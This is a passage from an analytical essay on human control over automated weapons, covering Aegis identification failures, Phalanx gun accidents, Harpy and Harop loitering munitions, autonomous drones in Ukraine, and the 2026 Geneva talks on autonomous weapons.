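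The staff's position was much like being on the loop. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that a strike group works by "command by negation", in which the cruiser acts as it sees fit unless the admiral or the battle watch captain objects. The staff were supervising other people, but their silence had the same effect as an operator's under Auto-Special. Eyer also writes that at least one person announced over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to be heard.

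The faulty IFF could mislead the crew as well as deprive them of information. Let *r* be the probability that a friendly aircraft's reply reaches the ship's screens. A missile never replies, so silence is 1/(1 − *r*) times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If *r* is 0.99 with working equipment, silence is 100 times as likely from a missile. If a fault reduces *r* to 0.5, it is only twice as likely. Suppose four friendly aircraft are in the air for every missile. A silent track is then a missile 96% of the time with working equipment, but only 33% of the time with faulty equipment. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a crew that doesn't know about a fault can reason sensibly from the screen and still be badly wrong.

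Eyer says that Aegis sends an IFF query before any missile shot and blocks the launch if a friendly reply comes back. He wrote, before the investigation came out, that replies sometimes got stuck in the ship's software and that the Navy had not told the crew about the fault. A Navy officer later confirmed to TWZ that the fleet had had an IFF software problem. A safeguard that fails this way gives false reassurance, because a shot the system allows looks like one it has checked.

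Automation bias fits this case better than it fits the Vincennes. Investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), and the crew should have recognised from several pieces of evidence that the jets were friendly. The mistake looks most like an omission error, since the crew missed what the equipment failed to flag. Still, some of the fault lies with those who knew about the malfunction and did not pass it on.

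Investigators mainly blamed the cruiser's captain and called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that he had low situation awareness and that his team could not help him regain it, so hindsight bias may have influenced their verdict, as Hawley thought it had influenced the Army board's findings on the F/A-18 in 2003. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", in that sailors did not challenge a mistake firmly enough. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group.

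All this weakens the Navy's claim to have solved the problem, but it doesn't refute Kahn and colleagues. More than 30 American warships took part in the fighting, and the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces over 200 times before the Gettysburg fired, so two wrong shots in one night look like a rare failure. A large team can correct a machine's mistakes, but only if its members know which equipment is broken and are willing to interrupt their captain.

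### Phalanx and the last six seconds

Aegis crews usually have minutes, or at least tens of seconds, to decide whether to fire. Operators of Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, have far less time because it engages missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a Navy training text, describes Phalanx as essentially a stand-alone system with an automatic and a manual anti-air mode. In automatic mode, the gun searches, tracks, selects targets and fires by itself. In manual mode, it does the same but waits for an operator before firing. It evaluates objects by their movement, including whether they are approaching, how fast, and whether they could hit the ship, and does not use identification friend or foe (IFF).

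Suppose a missile flies at 300 metres a second. A nautical mile is 1,852 metres, so the missile covers the last one in 1,852 / 300, or about 6.2 seconds. The gun cannot use all of that time. If it must hit the missile at least 500 metres away, to keep the wreckage off the ship, and its rounds need half a second to get there, then it has to fire within

(1,852 − 500) / 300 − 0.5 ≈ 4 seconds.

For a missile flying at 700 metres a second, the same calculation leaves about 1.4 seconds. In that time a supervisor would have to notice the target, doubt that it is a threat, check it against another source and press a button. Giving the supervisor longer doesn't help, because a real missile would come 700 metres closer with each extra second. The supervisor can therefore use the veto in time only if they already have a reason to doubt the target.

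People therefore control Phalanx mainly through decisions they make beforehand. They choose when to switch it to automatic, which targets it may engage based on their speed and direction, and when to hold its fire because friendly ships or aircraft are near. Its two best-known accidents trace back to such decisions.

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired an anti-ship missile towards the battleship USS Missouri, which launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, the USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode. It locked on to the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody was killed. The gun could not detect that a friendly ship was in its line of fire, so the crew had to prevent such accidents by limiting where it could shoot.

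During a 1996 exercise in the Pacific, an American A-6E was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri when the ship's Phalanx locked on to the aircraft instead and shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before the aircraft had left its engagement zone. Waiting a little longer would have prevented the accident, but a veto after the gun opened fire would probably have come too late.

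Keeping a Phalanx on standby also has dangers. When an Iraqi jet attacked the USS Stark in 1987, the ship's Phalanx was on standby and never fired. Two missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors.

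## Loitering munitions: Harpy and the drones used in Ukraine

A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft that searches an area and destroys its target by crashing into it. Like Phalanx, it works largely on decisions people make beforehand. Phalanx stays on its ship, so the people who set its limits are nearby when it fires, but a loitering munition may strike hours later and a hundred kilometres away.

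### Harpy and Harop

Israel Aerospace Industries developed Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air-defence radars. According to Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, people choose when to launch it, where it searches and which radar frequencies it looks for. Harpy then flies to the area and circles, with a total endurance of nine hours according to its maker. If it picks up a matching signal, it can dive on the source without anyone's approval. It carries a radio receiver but no camera, so nobody can see what it is about to hit.

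Harpy can break off an attack, but only in response to its target. If the radar goes silent, the weapon returns to circling. The enemy's radar crew can therefore stop the attack by switching off, while the people who launched the original version cannot stop it at all. (The company developed a data link for choosing targets remotely in the early 2000s, so this may not be true of every Harpy.)

The original Harpy is therefore out of the loop. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, a person decides to destroy any enemy radar within a general area and period, and Harpy selects the specific radar.

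Some people think the decision to launch is all the human control the weapon needs. Whoever fires a homing missile often can't call it back either, and nobody thinks the missile is acting alone. A commander who launches a Harpy knows it will hit a certain kind of radar, in a certain place, within hours. Air-defence radars are military equipment, and their transmissions reveal them.

This argument is good when the commander knows who is operating radars in the area, but it gets weaker as the search gets longer and wider. A homing missile searches a small area for a short time. A Harpy searches a larger area for longer, so it may find a radar that arrived after the launch, or one parked beside a block of flats that the Harpy would not detect.

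Harop, which the same company unveiled in 2009, has a camera and a two-way data link. The operator directs it to an area, picks a target on the video and orders the attack. The operator can also break off the attack and try again with the same aircraft. As advertised, Harop has a human in the loop. But Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, cite analysts who say that it can home in on radars with no human involvement.

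The camera gives the operator more control, but it also lets Harop attack targets that emit no signal, which Harpy cannot find. In 2016 an Armenian defence spokesman said that Azerbaijan had used a Harop against a bus carrying military volunteers, killing seven. Mini Harpy, a smaller model from 2019, has both kinds of sensor and can attack radars by itself or wait for an operator's approval. Which of the three categories it belongs to therefore depends on a setting that outsiders usually can't see.

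### What manufacturers say about human approval

To find out how common human approval is, Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions by makers in Israel, the United States, China, Russia, Turkey and five other places. They recorded what each weapon can do by itself and what its operator does. They used material from manufacturers and defence ministries where possible, and filled the gaps with news reports, other catalogues and social media.

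All 24 weapons seemed able to navigate by themselves to some degree. Most makers said that an operator had to approve each strike, and most of the weapons reportedly let the operator call off a strike. At least eight appeared to have software for recognising targets or other objects. Bode and Watts conclude that direct human control over targeting is a widely accepted principle, but that the weapons also seem to have a "latent" ability to attack without it.

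They acknowledge that company brochures prove little. A company may exaggerate its product's autonomy to buyers and later play it down to diplomats. Brochures also don't show which settings an army uses in combat or what its rules of engagement require.

The Turkish company STM advertised its Kargu-2 in 2018 as an "autonomous" attack drone. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used such weapons against retreating troops, and that the weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity". STM then dropped the word "autonomous" and said that the operator carries out every strike. Bode and Watts think the company probably changed only how it described the drone. The UN panel did not explicitly say which mode the Kargu-2 was in or whether it had killed anyone, so this was not a confirmed case of a drone choosing human targets by itself.

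Bode and Watts also argue that loitering munitions already appear to have reduced the quality of human control. Their catalogue can't establish this, because it doesn't compare these weapons with what soldiers used before. The operator of a small loitering munition can often watch it arrive and call it back, which a mortar crew can't do with a shell. Their argument is more convincing for weapons that people launch before knowing what they will hit.

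### What drones in Ukraine do by themselves

In the best-documented form of autonomy in Ukraine, an operator finds a target on video and marks it, and software on the drone steers only the last stretch of the flight. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, wrote that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

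Trench Art, a site that covers the war, reports that Ukraine's small drones flown by video began to get this guidance on a large scale in 2025, and its longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes add-on software that Ukrainian companies are developing for many kinds of drone. The software can recognise targets and steer towards them, though recognising a target is different from deciding to attack it.

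On the Russian side, the clearest example is Molniya, a cheap attack drone made of foam and plywood. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, explains that the operator locks on to a target and the software then follows it as a moving object that stands out from its background, without classifying it as a tank or anything else. All mass-produced versions have this tracking feature. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the more expensive Lancet, so such simple guidance is now routine.

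Claims about Lancet need more caution. Its maker, ZALA Aero, credits it with hitting fast targets, including a Ukrainian naval drone. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that a person had probably steered the Lancet to the end of that attack. But a Lancet operator said in an interview that he can switch on an aid called "Ira" that takes over during the final approach. Even if he is right, a person has already chosen the target by then.

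Accounts of Bumblebee, a drone launched by Ukrainian forces, also mix sales material with observed use. *Ukranian Drones*, a press feature, describes one hitting a building that human-piloted drones had missed. Its figure of more than 1,000 combat flights comes from a manufacturer's pamphlet. The strike is evidence that the guidance can work, but the number of flights doesn't measure how often it does.

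The Russian V2U is the most serious candidate for a weapon that chooses its own targets. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, through which an operator could have kept some contact. Those from October and November had no modem or other external communication system, and rely on an onboard computer that can run image-recognition software. Bondar also cites observations of V2Us selecting targets independently and using visual markings to coordinate in groups. She concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat, and has continued to do so despite civilian casualties.

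The missing modem is strong evidence that nobody could intervene once those drones were in the air. It is weaker evidence that the drones chose their own targets, because a drone without a radio can also fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch. The evidence that they did choose comes from their software and behaviour, and much of it was reported by Ukraine, which is at war with the drones' user but also has the wreckage. It therefore seems right to say that the drones "likely" chose their own targets.

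The evidence that Ukrainian weapons do the same is weaker. In January 2023 Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called removing the human from the loop "a logical and inevitable next step", but he was making a prediction.

Good figures on accuracy are scarce. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) cites an earlier report in which Bondar estimated that AI-enabled drones can often achieve their objective with one or two per target instead of eight or nine. If every drone has the same independent chance *p* of success, it takes 1/*p* drones on average to succeed once, so her estimate would mean that *p* rises from about 12% to between 50% and 100%. But "can often" suggests good conditions, and the estimate measures whether drones achieve their objective, not how often software would pick the wrong target if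 it made the choice.

CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* reports that trees can confuse the drones' targeting software and that it sometimes mistakes glints on puddles for vehicles. Operators have to double-check its automatic locks, which they can do only while they are still receiving video from the drone.

### Losing the link during a flight

Radio signals weaken with distance, hills and buildings block them, and jammers overwhelm them with noise. A drone often loses its link as it descends towards the enemy, just when its operator most wants to see what is there.

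Suppose an operator marks a truck and the link fails when the drone is 500 metres away. At 25 metres a second, the drone flies for another 20 seconds, during which nobody can stop it and the operator won't know if a bus pulls up beside the truck.

At the start of this flight the operator is in the loop. If the operator orders the attack and can still call it off, their role for those few seconds is like that of someone on the loop. Once the link fails, they have no role. If the drone then keeps following the truck, it is much like a homing missile, and a person has at least chosen what it will hit. If it loses the truck and looks for another target, it is operating fully out of the loop.

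Software like Molniya's weakens this distinction. It tracks contrast and movement and cannot recognize a truck, so it could in principle switch to another object that crosses its view. The operator's choice would then have started the attack without determining what the drone hit.

Armies can counter jamming without accepting this. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect, and CEPA says these simpler drones dominate the battlefield. The cable adds weight, however, and reduces the drone's payload and endurance. Russia has also turned to mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay the signal to one another, according to The Strategist, an Australian defence publication. Armies therefore choose onboard guidance partly for range and cost.

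Bode and Watts recommend that munitions deactivate or destroy themselves if they lose contact with the operator. This would keep a person in control, but the enemy could then defeat every such weapon with a jammer. An army under heavy jamming is unlikely to accept that rule unless it can maintain the link another way or has another weapon that works.

### Control before launch

The alternative is to limit the weapon so tightly beforehand that losing contact matters less. Bode and Watts propose such limits, several of which the International Committee of the Red Cross also proposes. They say the weapon should attack only objects that are military by nature, and never people. They also say users should restrict how long and how widely it can search, and keep autonomous versions out of populated areas.

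A simple calculation shows how these limits work together. Suppose that objects which match the weapon's target description, but which the commander would not want to hit, appear at random at a rate of *ρ* per square kilometre per hour. A weapon that searches an area *A* for a time *T*, and detects everything there, meets *ρAT* of them on average. The chance of meeting at least one is

1 − e^(−*ρAT*).

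Suppose *ρ* is 0.0001, or one such object per 1,000 square kilometres every ten hours (an invented figure). The chance is about 30% if the weapon searches a square 20 kilometres across for nine hours, and about 0.1% if it searches a square 5 kilometres across for half an hour. These figures overstate the danger somewhat, since the weapon may destroy a proper target first. Limits on area and duration reduce *A* and *T*, while a narrow target description and the absence of civilians reduce *ρ*.

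The weak point is *ρ*, because somebody has to estimate it before launch. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also relied on criteria set in advance, which were too broad. A limit on target type protects people only if it describes the target well and the sensor can apply that description.

### Current rules and the Geneva talks

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person in the loop, and officials have much discretion over what counts as "appropriate". It does provide for some control before launch, through testing that should show a weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its users intend, or stop or seek further human input if it cannot.

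The directive also states that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed craft loses contact, it should not select targets that no authorised operator has chosen. A drone that loses contact could meet this rule if it continues towards a truck its operator marked, but not if it looks for a different truck.

A UN group of government experts has spent years working on a text under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group's May 2025 draft, which was not binding, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That phrase could cover a live veto, limits set beforehand or both, which helps explain why states with different aims could discuss it. In September 2026 the group adopted a report that Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes as heavily watered down.

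The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was also removed on the last night. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text. Ziegler (2026) likewise reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the 128 member states could not agree to negotiate a binding ban.

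The experts will continue drafting until 2028, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. The conference left them to recommend whether the result should be legally binding. They work by consensus, so any one state can block a recommendation.

### Over the weapon's whole life, or at the moment of attack?

Many governments in these talks say that human control should extend over a weapon's development, deployment and use. Their case is strong because the last few seconds are often the worst time to exercise control. The Tornado's crew would have been safer if someone had narrowed the Patriot's criteria weeks earlier. Engineers can test a limit on the search area, and lawyers can review it calmly. The limit also still works when the operator is tired or the enemy is jamming the radio.

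Those who insist on control at the moment of attack reply that the facts change after launch. The laws of war require attackers to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and that harm depends on who is near the target when the weapon arrives. A commander can only predict who will be there. Someone watching live may see a family walk into view, or a soldier trying to surrender, and call off the attack. Bode and Watts add that people can show mercy even when a target fits the description, which is not possible if software makes the decision.

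Few people who want live control object to advance limits, and Bode and Watts recommend both. The harder disagreement is over whether advance limits can replace live control when the operator has no link to the weapon. They probably can for a weapon that spends twenty minutes over open sea looking for one type of naval radar. When a drone searches a town for vehicles or people, too much can change after launch for advance limits to be enough. If Bondar is right about the V2U, Russia has already accepted that risk, and nobody could have called off an attack on civilians by the versions without a modem.
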